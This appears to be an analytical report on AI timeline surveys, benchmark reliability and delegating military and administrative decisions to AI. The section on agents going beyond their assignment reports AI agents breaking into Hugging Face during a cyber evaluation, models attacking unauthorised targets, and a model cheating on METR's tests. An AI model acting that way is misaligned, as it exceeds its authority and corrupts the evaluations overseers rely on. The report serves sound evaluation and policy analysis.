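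Another set of answers casts doubt on the 69-year gap. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people in all professions 30 years after high-level machine intelligence, and the median answer was 60%. The difference between two averaged dates need not equal the expected wait between the two events. Still, if machines will probably be vastly better in every profession within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, they should be merely better and cheaper sooner than that. The most likely explanation is that much of the gap comes from how people respond to the two sets of questions. If so, neither date deserves much trust on its own.

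One option is to pool the two sets of answers and report a range. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends saying that experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single year, although pooling assumes that the two questions concern the same event. The range is also less useful for planning, since 55 years covers several generations of equipment and entire careers.

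### Six forecasts from 2016, ten years on

Some of the forecasts for single tasks can now be checked, though those for all tasks and all jobs cannot be yet. Experts surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at translation by 2024, school essays by 2026, truck driving by 2027, retail work by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and surgery by 2053. The table compares these dates with the 2023 answers, as Grace and colleagues chart them, and with the state of each task in late 2026.

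| What the survey asked about | 2016 answer | 2023 answer | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating most kinds of text between widely used languages as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | Before 2040 | Met |
| Writing a school history essay that earns a high grade and passes a plagiarism check | 2026 | Before 2040 | Met |
| Doing a truck driver's whole occupation better and more cheaply | 2027 | After 2027, before 2040 | Not met; driverless trucks carry freight on some routes |
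| Doing a retail salesperson's whole occupation better and more cheaply | 2031 | After 2031, before 2040 | Not met |
| Writing fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | Before 2040 | Unsettled |
| Doing a surgeon's whole occupation better and more cheaply | 2053 | After 2053 | Not met |

In several of these rows, whether machines have met the standard depends on its exact wording. For translation, the standard is a person who speaks both languages but has no training as a translator. General-purpose language models meet it for ordinary text in the major languages. The standard does not require them to match a professional interpreter at a treaty negotiation, so a ministry that needs one cannot use this row to judge whether a machine could do the job.

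A language model can easily get an essay past a plagiarism check because it seldom copies long passages. A teacher may still suspect that a machine wrote the essay, but the question does not cover that. Respondents in 2023 predicted that machines would manage this task in the future, nearly a year after students had begun handing in essays by ChatGPT. They could not give a past date because they were asked how many years remained, and AI Impacts had kept all the 2016 tasks on the list whether or not it thought machines had already managed them.

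Truck driving is an occupation in the survey, so a machine must do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. A truck that drives itself on a motorway between two depots does the longest part of the job, but it does not reverse into a crowded yard, check the load, or deal with a customer who refuses the delivery. The date forecast in 2016 is still a year away, but the 2023 respondents had already moved it later, along with the dates for retail and surgery.

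Whether a machine can write a bestseller is harder to judge. The survey requires only that a well-funded laboratory could produce such a book within a year, and sales depend on publicity and the author's name as well as the writing. If a book sold because a machine wrote it, its sales would show little about its quality. A good machine-written book published under a false name might never be identified as a machine's work.

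The Go question on AI Impacts' list asks when a machine will beat people after playing only as many games as they have. The short label "Go" can mislead readers into thinking this has already happened, because machines have beaten the world's best players. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, while a professional plays perhaps some tens of thousands in a lifetime, so the program's victory does not meet the standard. This stricter standard matters for security work, where a system may have to learn from a handful of examples.

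The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the order of these milestones roughly correctly but misjudged the time between them. They expected machines to master essay writing and truck driving one year apart, but machines mastered essays several years early and will probably master truck driving later than predicted. Respondents in 2023 considered some harder computer tasks, and gave at least an even chance that by 2028 a machine could build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model by itself. AISI's Zero Energy results suggest that both are likely to happen on time or early.

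So experts do not always underestimate AI. When AI Impacts repeated its 2016 questions about 18 tasks, respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. Their errors seem to depend on the kind of work. They underestimated systems that handle text and code and overestimated systems that have to act in the physical world, although six tasks are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Who answers, and who does not

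About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took its survey, and about 10% did in 2024. If researchers who expect rapid progress are more likely to answer, the forecast dates will be too early. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the response rate as normal for such a large mailing. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

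To reduce bias, her team wrote individually to every author it could reach, paid people to take part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few people left after seeing what the questions were about. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied, and found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia answered at only 84% of the average rate. These researchers tend to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner than others, so more answers from them would have brought the forecast date forward slightly.

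Grace mostly defends a different result, the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction. Her strongest evidence is that respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. This is a good reply to the charge that worried people inflated the risk figures. It gives less support to the forecast dates, because someone can be excited about fast progress, and eager to answer a survey about it, without having thought about its social effects.

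The researchers who ran the 2024 survey also think that its pool probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees expected AI agents to get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. A survey that reaches mostly academics will therefore tend to give later dates.

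Company researchers may know more because they work with models before release, but they also have more at stake. In SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with current and former laboratory staff, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of her because it pays her. Nobody has a sample that is both well informed and disinterested, and 25 interviews cannot show how much the two groups differ.

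### A panel of experts and superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a panel that also includes "superforecasters", people with a record of predicting well. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed them alongside AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They stayed accurate on geopolitical questions over several years, but that does not show they can predict when something will be invented decades from now.

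Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's most recent answers on timelines, from April and May 2026. The median forecast is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert puts it at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. To count as AGI, a system must do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

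The panel is more cautious than the eight-year gap between its 2050 date and AI Impacts' 2042 suggests, because the panel's date is conditional on arrival this century. An 80% chance of arrival this century, with half of that chance falling before 2050, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, though multiplying two medians is imprecise. The 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance by 2042, for a milestone that also includes physical work. The two definitions are not strictly comparable, though, because the survey has no 90th-percentile requirement.

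Other definitions give other dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes the authors' survey from 2012 and 2013, which defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance by some time between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts uses the same term for a much harder target. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 22.3% thought that AGI already existed. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but some of these researchers surely disagree with the others about what "AGI" means rather than about what machines can do.

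The institute has had trouble with wording too. One of its questions asked panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress. The average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but changed the report after a critic, titotal, objected, according to *Introducing LEAP*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The objection was correct, because an expert who answers 23% might see a 23% chance of a transformation that everybody would recognise, or might be sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid.

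In a 2026 post on the future of AI research, the institute says recent benchmark results indicate that the panel's median expert substantially underestimates progress. The general public seems to be further off. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For instance, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median answer was 10%. The median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

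The successive AI Impacts surveys also suggest that experts underestimate progress. The date for every task has moved earlier each time, from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and then 2042. Good forecasters should revise in both directions, because if they could predict the direction of their next revision, they would make it now. But three revisions, only one of them very large, are weak evidence of a consistent bias, and the date for every occupation moved 28 years later before it moved earlier. Benchmark results also don't translate directly into the date when a machine can do a job. A planner has reason to treat the published dates for desk work as somewhat late, but can't calculate how late.

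### What a policy-maker can do with the dates

These surveys are good evidence that informed people take seriously the possibility that machines will soon outperform people. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and opinion has since shifted toward earlier dates. A 10% chance is enough to justify modest precautions. A benefits agency can write a break clause into its software contract, and an army can avoid ordering equipment that would be useless if image analysis became much cheaper. But a 10% chance is a poor reason for the army to close the school that trains its analysts, because it would need years to replace them if the machines turned out not to be good enough.

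The dates help much less in deciding when to hand over a particular task. AI Impacts' list has 39 tasks, and a few come close to government work, such as finding and patching a security flaw, or recognising an object after seeing it once. None of them covers recognising a launcher on blurred drone video while an enemy tries to hide it. An army can find out whether a system can do that only by testing it on the army's own footage. For the next year or two, measurements of the length of tasks that current systems can complete are also better evidence than opinions about the 2040s.

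The forecasts cover only what machines will be able to do, so they don't show that an office may hand a task over to them. Someone who wants to change a law that requires an official to decide might cite the surveys to argue that machines will soon decide more accurately. They would still need to argue separately that the law was meant to protect accuracy.

One question from 2023 bears directly on an office's duty to give reasons. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system would explain its internal process correctly and intelligibly. About 61% of respondents thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and about 20% thought it likely or very likely. An agency that expects to rely on a machine's own explanation of why it refused a claim is more optimistic than most of the researchers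 surveyed.

Grace asks readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates" and thinks they should prompt urgent, dedicated analysis more often than action based on the exact numbers. A welfare office could start that analysis with a few hundred old claims whose correct outcome is known. It could decide beforehand what error rate it would accept, then test each new system on the same claims and repeat the test every year. The office could use the results to decide whether to delegate the task or wait, regardless of whether the experts meant 2042 or 2098.

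## Why does beating people on a test not settle the matter?

A welfare office that tests a program on old claims may find that the program makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. The test shows how often the program errs on those claims, one at a time, when nobody is trying to fool it. Handing over the work can still go badly if the program must detect something rare, a job takes many steps, a single failure would be disastrous, or the cases change. A better program reduces these problems but seldom removes them.

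### Rare threats and false alarms

Suppose a border agency screens 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 100 are threats. Its program flags 99% of the threats and 1% of everyone else. It therefore raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are right. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined, which here is 1 in 10,000. If b is the base rate, s the share of threats that the program catches, and f the share of harmless people that it flags, then the share of alarms that are right is

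s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

A test can easily make a screening program's alarms look more reliable than they would be at a border. A developer who wants enough threats to measure anything will probably build a test with far more of them than a border sees, perhaps 500 threats and 500 harmless travellers. A program that catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless travellers would raise 495 true alarms and 5 false ones on that test, so 99% of its alarms would be right. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because if one traveller in 10,000 at the border is a threat, a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.99% of travellers correctly.

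Doing better than people doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the agency's officers catch 90% of threats and wrongly flag 5% of harmless travellers, raising 90 true alarms and 49,995 false ones. The program is clearly better than the officers, yet about 99% of the people it flags are harmless. For half its alarms to be right, it would have to flag no more than about 1 in 10,000 harmless travellers.

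How much this matters depends on what the agency does when the program flags someone. The program is excellent as a first screen, since it narrows a million people to about 10,100 and misses only one threat. Interviewing each of them for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours. If the agency instead cancelled the visas of everyone flagged, it would wrong almost 10,000 harmless people to stop 99 threats. A second test of the same quality, applied to those flagged, would leave about 98 threats and 100 harmless people, but only if its errors were unrelated to the first test's. A second program trained on the same data would probably flag many of the same harmless people.

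Base rates also vary from place to place. If one in ten vehicles in an area is a missile launcher, about 92% of the alarms from a program with the same error rates will be correct. An army can raise the base rate by using other intelligence to decide where to look, so the same software may work well for one unit and give another too many false alarms.

### Long tasks

If a program gets each step of a ten-step task right 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). The same program would score 95% on a test of single steps.

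METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests whole tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt each task several times. It then fits a curve to the results. In a March post on its statistical model, METR (2026) gives a formula that amounts to

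p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish one of AISI's cyber ranges, has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that its 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, so raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the task length to about a fifth. If we take the 50% horizon to be exactly 16 hours and extend the same curve, the 99% horizon is about four minutes.

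Those four minutes illustrate the shape of the curve and are not a measurement. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) explains that fitting a 99% horizon would take a much larger and better set of tasks. Even the published horizons are rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

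As a check, METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for a few failures on very easy tasks. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over 2 hours. A horizon that is a few hours longer is therefore little reason for a buyer to prefer one model to another.

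The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a low bar, and argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph using it does not address reliable performance at all. METR largely agrees about the measure's limits. It warned in its January note that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, when failures are costly and hard to notice. But the 80% horizon is rising quickly too. The best was 1.5 hours when the Forecasting Research Institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, and Mythos Preview had doubled it by 8 May. The median expert in that survey expected a model to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028.

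Repeated attempts help less when a model consistently fails the same tasks. If a model failed at random half the time, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts don't help with tasks the model always fails, but an office that can recognise beforehand which tasks it always completes can delegate those with much better than 50% reliability.

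METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, since they are self-contained and a computer can score the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, although most of the human times are estimates. METR also added open-ended tasks, such as designing a new evaluation of AI models. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

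OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

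In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam tries to turn such company data into time horizons. He puts the 80% horizon on real research work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer. Some of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers new to a project, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. Researchers also give their agents some ambiguous or impossible tasks, and Naam had to adjust the OpenAI figure for these. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but a gap this large is a good reason for an agency to distrust any horizon it has not measured on its own work.

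### How many clean trials are enough?

Some tasks allow almost no failures. If a warning system mistakes a research rocket for a missile attack even once, an excellent average score elsewhere would not make up for it. The direct way to show that failures are very rare is to run many trials without one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials with no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is close to 3/n for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

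By this rule, 300 trials without a failure show a failure rate below about 1 in 100, and 3,000 show one below about 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, it takes about 4,700 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. METR similarly estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length.

METR wants diverse tasks because a narrow set may leave out the kind the system fails on. Security tests need variety too, because 3,000 consecutive video frames of one lorry are closer to one trial than to 3,000. The answers used for marking must also be more reliable than the system under test. If analysts mislabel 2% of camouflaged launchers, nobody can use their labels to confirm that a program fails only once in 1,000 cases, because most of its apparent failures would be the analysts' mistakes.

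Wars and crises are too rare to provide enough trials for the largest decisions. A government that faced one serious crisis a year would need 3,000 years to collect enough trials. If a system had advised well in all 20 crises it faced, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

Single strikes accumulate much faster. US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, with help from AI systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. At that pace, an army could reach 3,000 trials in three days. But those trials would come after the decision to use the system, against one enemy on one kind of terrain, and a strike can be counted as error-free only if someone finds out what it hit. The pace also makes a given failure rate more harmful, because a system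 that picked the wrong target once in 1,000 times would do so about once a day.

### When the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the cases in real use resemble the cases in the test. When they differ, researchers call this distribution shift. The invented example below compares a program with human analysts at classifying vehicles, first on a test where 10% of the images show fog and then in a winter when 70% do.

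| | Clear weather | Fog | Whole test | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 99% | 60% | 95% | 72% |
| Analysts | 94% | 84% | 93% | 87% |

The program beats the analysts on the test but loses badly to them in winter, when more of the images are foggy, even though neither's ability to see through fog has changed. An army could predict this if it kept separate scores for each kind of weather, but not from the overall score alone. Separate scores help only if somebody thinks of fog beforehand and collects enough foggy images.

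Changing the software around a model can greatly change its test score. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, when the set-up let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7% when the set-up did not. An office that reads about the higher score may install the model in software that produces results closer to the lower one.

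A model's performance also depends on the type of input. METR reported in its January note that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because models perceived images poorly. Models have improved since, but an agency that wants a system to read drone video still learns little from a test on code.

### Opponents who deceive on purpose

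An opponent will look for a program's weaknesses. A program that fails on one image in 1,000 has a good record, but an opponent who discovers what such images have in common can paint that pattern on every lorry and make the failure routine. The 3/n rule does not apply here, because it assumes that cases arise without regard to the program's weaknesses.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) gave an early warning in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that finding and exploiting such weaknesses would become a permanent feature of military strategy. They worried most that armed forces would adapt large commercial or academic models that anyone could download. An enemy could study the public model at leisure, and its weaknesses would probably survive in the military version because adapting a model changes only a small part of the network. They recommended using several different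 models for the same job, so that an enemy who captured one could not predict the others. This costs more and may mean accepting some models that score slightly worse on tests, which a buyer who looks only at the scores will be reluctant to do.

The same weakness affects systems that look for intrusions in computer networks. An attacker who has learned how a classifier works can flood it with harmless activity that it flags, while making the real attack harder to detect. If an opponent did this to the border agency, raising its false alarms from about 10,000 to 30,000 and lowering the share of threats caught from 99% to 70%, only about 1 alarm in 430 would point to a real threat.

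Ordinary tests of AI models seldom include an opponent. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's acknowledgement that none of its original tasks involved other autonomous agents and very few punished mistakes. A rise from minutes to hours on the same kind of task is still evidence of growing skill, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether machines will replace knowledge workers. His criticism is much stronger when someone uses the benchmark to judge readiness for war, where an opponent is always present and mistakes are often irreversible.

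### Systems that keep learning

One answer to changing conditions and deceptive enemies is to let a system keep learning after deployment. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that large networks took days to train and struggled to adapt, while both sides in a fight constantly change tactics. A system that learned from yesterday's camouflage could recognise it today, and an enemy would find it harder to prepare a trick in advance.

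But a test result applies only to the version tested. If a system passes 3,000 trials and updates itself that night, the new version has, strictly speaking, no test record. Most of the findings may still hold after a small update, but nobody can assume this of a neural network, because training on new examples may change how it handles old ones. In her article for Homeland Security News Wire, the defence researcher Ayeza Areej describes certification as a finding that a system meets certain requirements under specified conditions at a particular time, and argues that it becomes less certain as the system keeps learning.

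The enemy can also influence what the system learns, since camouflage, decoys and electronic interference become part of its training data. An enemy might drive civilian lorries past a sensor, arranged like a missile convoy, until the system stopped reacting to that formation. Areej proposes limits on where and when adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and reliable ways to switch them off or reassess them. She notes that the recent drone attacks she discusses did not use weapons that adapted to battlefield data, so this danger is still mostly a prediction.

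A compromise is to collect new data in the field, retrain the system at headquarters, and release the new version only after it passes the old tests and some new ones. The army then fights with a system that is a few days or weeks out of date. Whether that is acceptable depends on how quickly the enemy changes its methods. A unit facing a new kind of jamming every week may reasonably want updates faster than the testers can approve them.

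### Agents that go beyond their assignment

A machine can also be very good at a task and do something that nobody authorised. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of their assignment. OpenAI later tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

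How reassuring the zero is depends on how many trials were run and how varied they were. By the 3/n rule, a clean record in 100 runs would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 3%. Variety matters because Astra did carry out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns led OpenAI to abandon the planned rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

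The agents that broke into Hugging Face were capable enough for their work, and less capable ones would probably have failed to get in. Competence therefore has to include staying within the assignment, which a score for reaching the goal does not measure. An office that gives an agent access to a database delegates limited authority. If the agent solves the problem by reading files outside that limit, it has failed, but its success rate will not show the failure.

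Cheating can also distort the score itself. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software, so the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. Greater intelligence alone does not seem to fix the problem. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often drifts away from what the user asked for. This is one commentator's impression, though it is consistent with OpenAI's decision to hold back the previous version.

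### People fail these tests too

Defenders of delegation can reply that people fail all of these tests too. People raise false alarms, lose track of long tasks, and fall for decoys, and no general has handled 3,000 crises without a failure. Defenders can argue that the machine's error rate should be compared with that of the people who would otherwise do the work, and that an agency that demands perfection only from machines will keep a worse system in place. The border example supports this reply. If the agency rejected the program because 99% of its alarms were false, it would go back to officers who flag about 40,000 more harmless travellers and miss nine more threats.

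Like Deeks's test for replacing people, this reply works only where somebody has measured both error rates, and often nobody has. METR's March post mentions research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks between once in 200 and once in 100 attempts. A person who fails once in 100 attempts would complete ten trivial steps in a row about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a machine that fails once in 20. But those human error rates cover only trivial tasks, and an analyst studying blurred images at the end of a night shift probably does much worse.

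A 50% time horizon of 16 hours means that a machine succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 16 hours. It does not measure how often people succeed, so it does not show whether the machine outperforms them, although people often read it that way. METR calculated the task times only from people's successful attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

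Equal error rates can also have unequal consequences. If three analysts each miss 5% of launchers, independently of one another, all three will miss the same launcher about once in 8,000 cases. Three copies of one program with the same miss rate will usually miss the same launchers, so the second and third copies add almost nothing. Human errors are not fully independent either, since analysts who went to the same school may overlook the same things. An agency therefore has to measure how often its people and its programs fail together as well as how often each fails alone.

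Deception is the hardest part of the comparison to make fair. Armies have long used dummy tanks to fool human observers, but a trick that works on people may fail against a machine that also uses heat or radar data. A program tested against decoys designed for human eyes will look better than it should, as will analysts tested against patterns designed to confuse a network. A fairer trial would give a team the same time and money to fool the analysts as to fool the program.

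## Which parts of a decision are more than prediction?

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, and bases its account of military AI on the difference between prediction and judgement. Prediction means filling in missing information, which includes recognising an object already in the picture as well as forecasting what will happen next. Judgement means deciding what is valuable, and how valuable it is. For example, an army may know exactly how often its program mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher, but it still has to decide how sure it must be before it fires. That depends on how bad a mistaken strike would be compared with letting a launcher escape, which no test of the program can measure.

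### Cheap prediction, dearer judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction and so raises demand for the things that go with it, mainly data and judgement, just as cheaper bread leads people to buy more butter. An army that can identify 1,000 vehicles a day instead of ten has to decide what to do about a hundred times as many. Earlier machines had a similar effect. When engines and guns took over movement and fire, and when digital networks took over much of the collection of data, armies needed more people elsewhere in the process.

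Judgement can become more valuable without more people exercising it. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so a developer can specify it in advance and the doctor has little left to decide. Treatment for diabetes or depression varies with the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case. In an army, problems that can be settled in advance concentrate decisions at the top, because one commander's judgement applies to thousands of cases. Problems that vary from case to case push decisions down to junior soldiers, who must understand local politics and recognise when the machine's data are unreliable.

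Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that commercial AI depends on good data and clear judgement, which may be missing in war. A news release from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, gives a contrasting example from the mining company Rio Tinto, which moves material in self-driving trucks. The company has plentiful data on its own roads, and nobody disputes what the trucks are for. People need to step in only when something blocks or closes a road.

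The 2020 paper sorts military tasks by these two conditions:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Ordering spare parts suits automation because an army has years of records and everyone wants the parts to arrive. Automation is more dangerous when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because the task looks ready for it. A weapon with a clear instruction to destroy launchers can still fire on civilians or friendly troops. In other tasks, data are plentiful but judgement is difficult. Sensors produce more reports than anyone can read, but someone has to notice when a change of mission makes yesterday's data irrelevant.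 Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that full automation is most likely in logistics and administration, and that poor data and difficult judgement, the worst conditions for machines, are also the most likely conditions during military operations. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) adds that armies that adopt AI will probably become more bureaucratic in order to use it, perhaps to the point where nobody can manage the complexity.

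The scheme is an argument from economics and military history, and nobody has measured where the boundaries between its categories lie. Language models have made sparse data less of an obstacle than it was in 2020, at least for text and code, but they have helped much less with difficult judgements. The labels are also broad. "Targeting", for example, covers both a ship shooting down a missile over open water and an aircraft bombing a house in a crowded city, which belong in different cells.

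Some of what makes command hard is prediction rather than judgement. According to an essay in Just Security on AI and statecraft, President Kennedy mainly needed to know during the Cuban Missile Crisis how far the Soviet Union was willing to go, which he could not learn from counting missiles. Soviet resolve was a fact about other people, though a well-hidden one, so estimating it was prediction from very poor data. Kennedy needed judgement to decide how much risk of nuclear war was worth taking to get the missiles out. Better intelligence might have improved the estimate, but he would still have had to make that decision.

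### How sure is sure enough?

The simplest case has two options, to act or not to act, and one unknown fact, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher. Let p be the probability that it is. Let F be the loss from acting by mistake, here by striking a harmless vehicle, and M the loss from mistakenly failing to act, here by letting a launcher escape. Both are measured relative to the outcome of the right decision.

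If the army strikes, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is pM. Striking is the better choice when

(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, F = M and the army should strike whenever p is above 0.5. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, F = 9M and the threshold is 9M / 10M, or 0.9. If a missed launcher is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1.

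Suppose a program gives a vehicle a 0.8 probability of being a launcher, and 80% of the vehicles it scores this way are launchers. A commander who thinks striking the wrong vehicle is as bad as missing a launcher will fire, but one who thinks it is nine times as bad will not. They agree about every fact, so more data of the kind the program already has will not settle their disagreement. Someone must still decide how bad each mistake is and answer for that decision.

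The same rule explains why the border agency in the earlier example could reasonably interview everyone its program flagged but not cancel all their visas. Only about 1% of those travellers were threats, so acting on a flag makes sense only if missing a threat is at least about 100 times as bad as acting against a harmless traveller. Most people would accept that missing a threat is that much worse than a needless ten-minute interview, but many would not accept that it is that much worse than wrongly cancelling a visa.

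Better prediction can also make judgement matter less, which Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument tends to obscure. If a sharper sensor raised the probability from 0.8 to 0.99, both commanders would fire, and so would anyone who thought a wrongful strike less than 99 times as bad as a missed launcher. People with very different values can use the same machine without disagreeing if its predictions are nearly always close to certain. Their differences matter in doubtful cases, which an enemy will try to create as often as possible.

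An enemy can also change how much harm a mistake does. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents of an army with good targeting software to present it with more morally fraught targets. If parking a launcher beside a school raises F from M to 9M, the probability needed to justify a strike rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A program that is 80% sure then no longer justifies a strike, though its accuracy is unchanged. Delegating the decision to a machine may also raise F. According to Just Security, research suggests that national security experts are less forgiving of an accidental attack by an AI-directed system than of a human error, partly from a wish to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". If so, an army should require a higher probability for an automated strike than for one its own officers decide on.

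The rule leaves out much of what real commanders can do. They can also wait, look again or fire a warning shot, and each option has its own drawbacks. In *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (2021), DeWees, Umphres and Tung, who were serving US Air Force officers, describe a fuller version with four steps: list the alternatives, list the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each result is worth. They would give machines the first three steps, with occasional human help, because people estimate probabilities badly and do even worse when they have to combine several. They would leave the fourth step to people alone.

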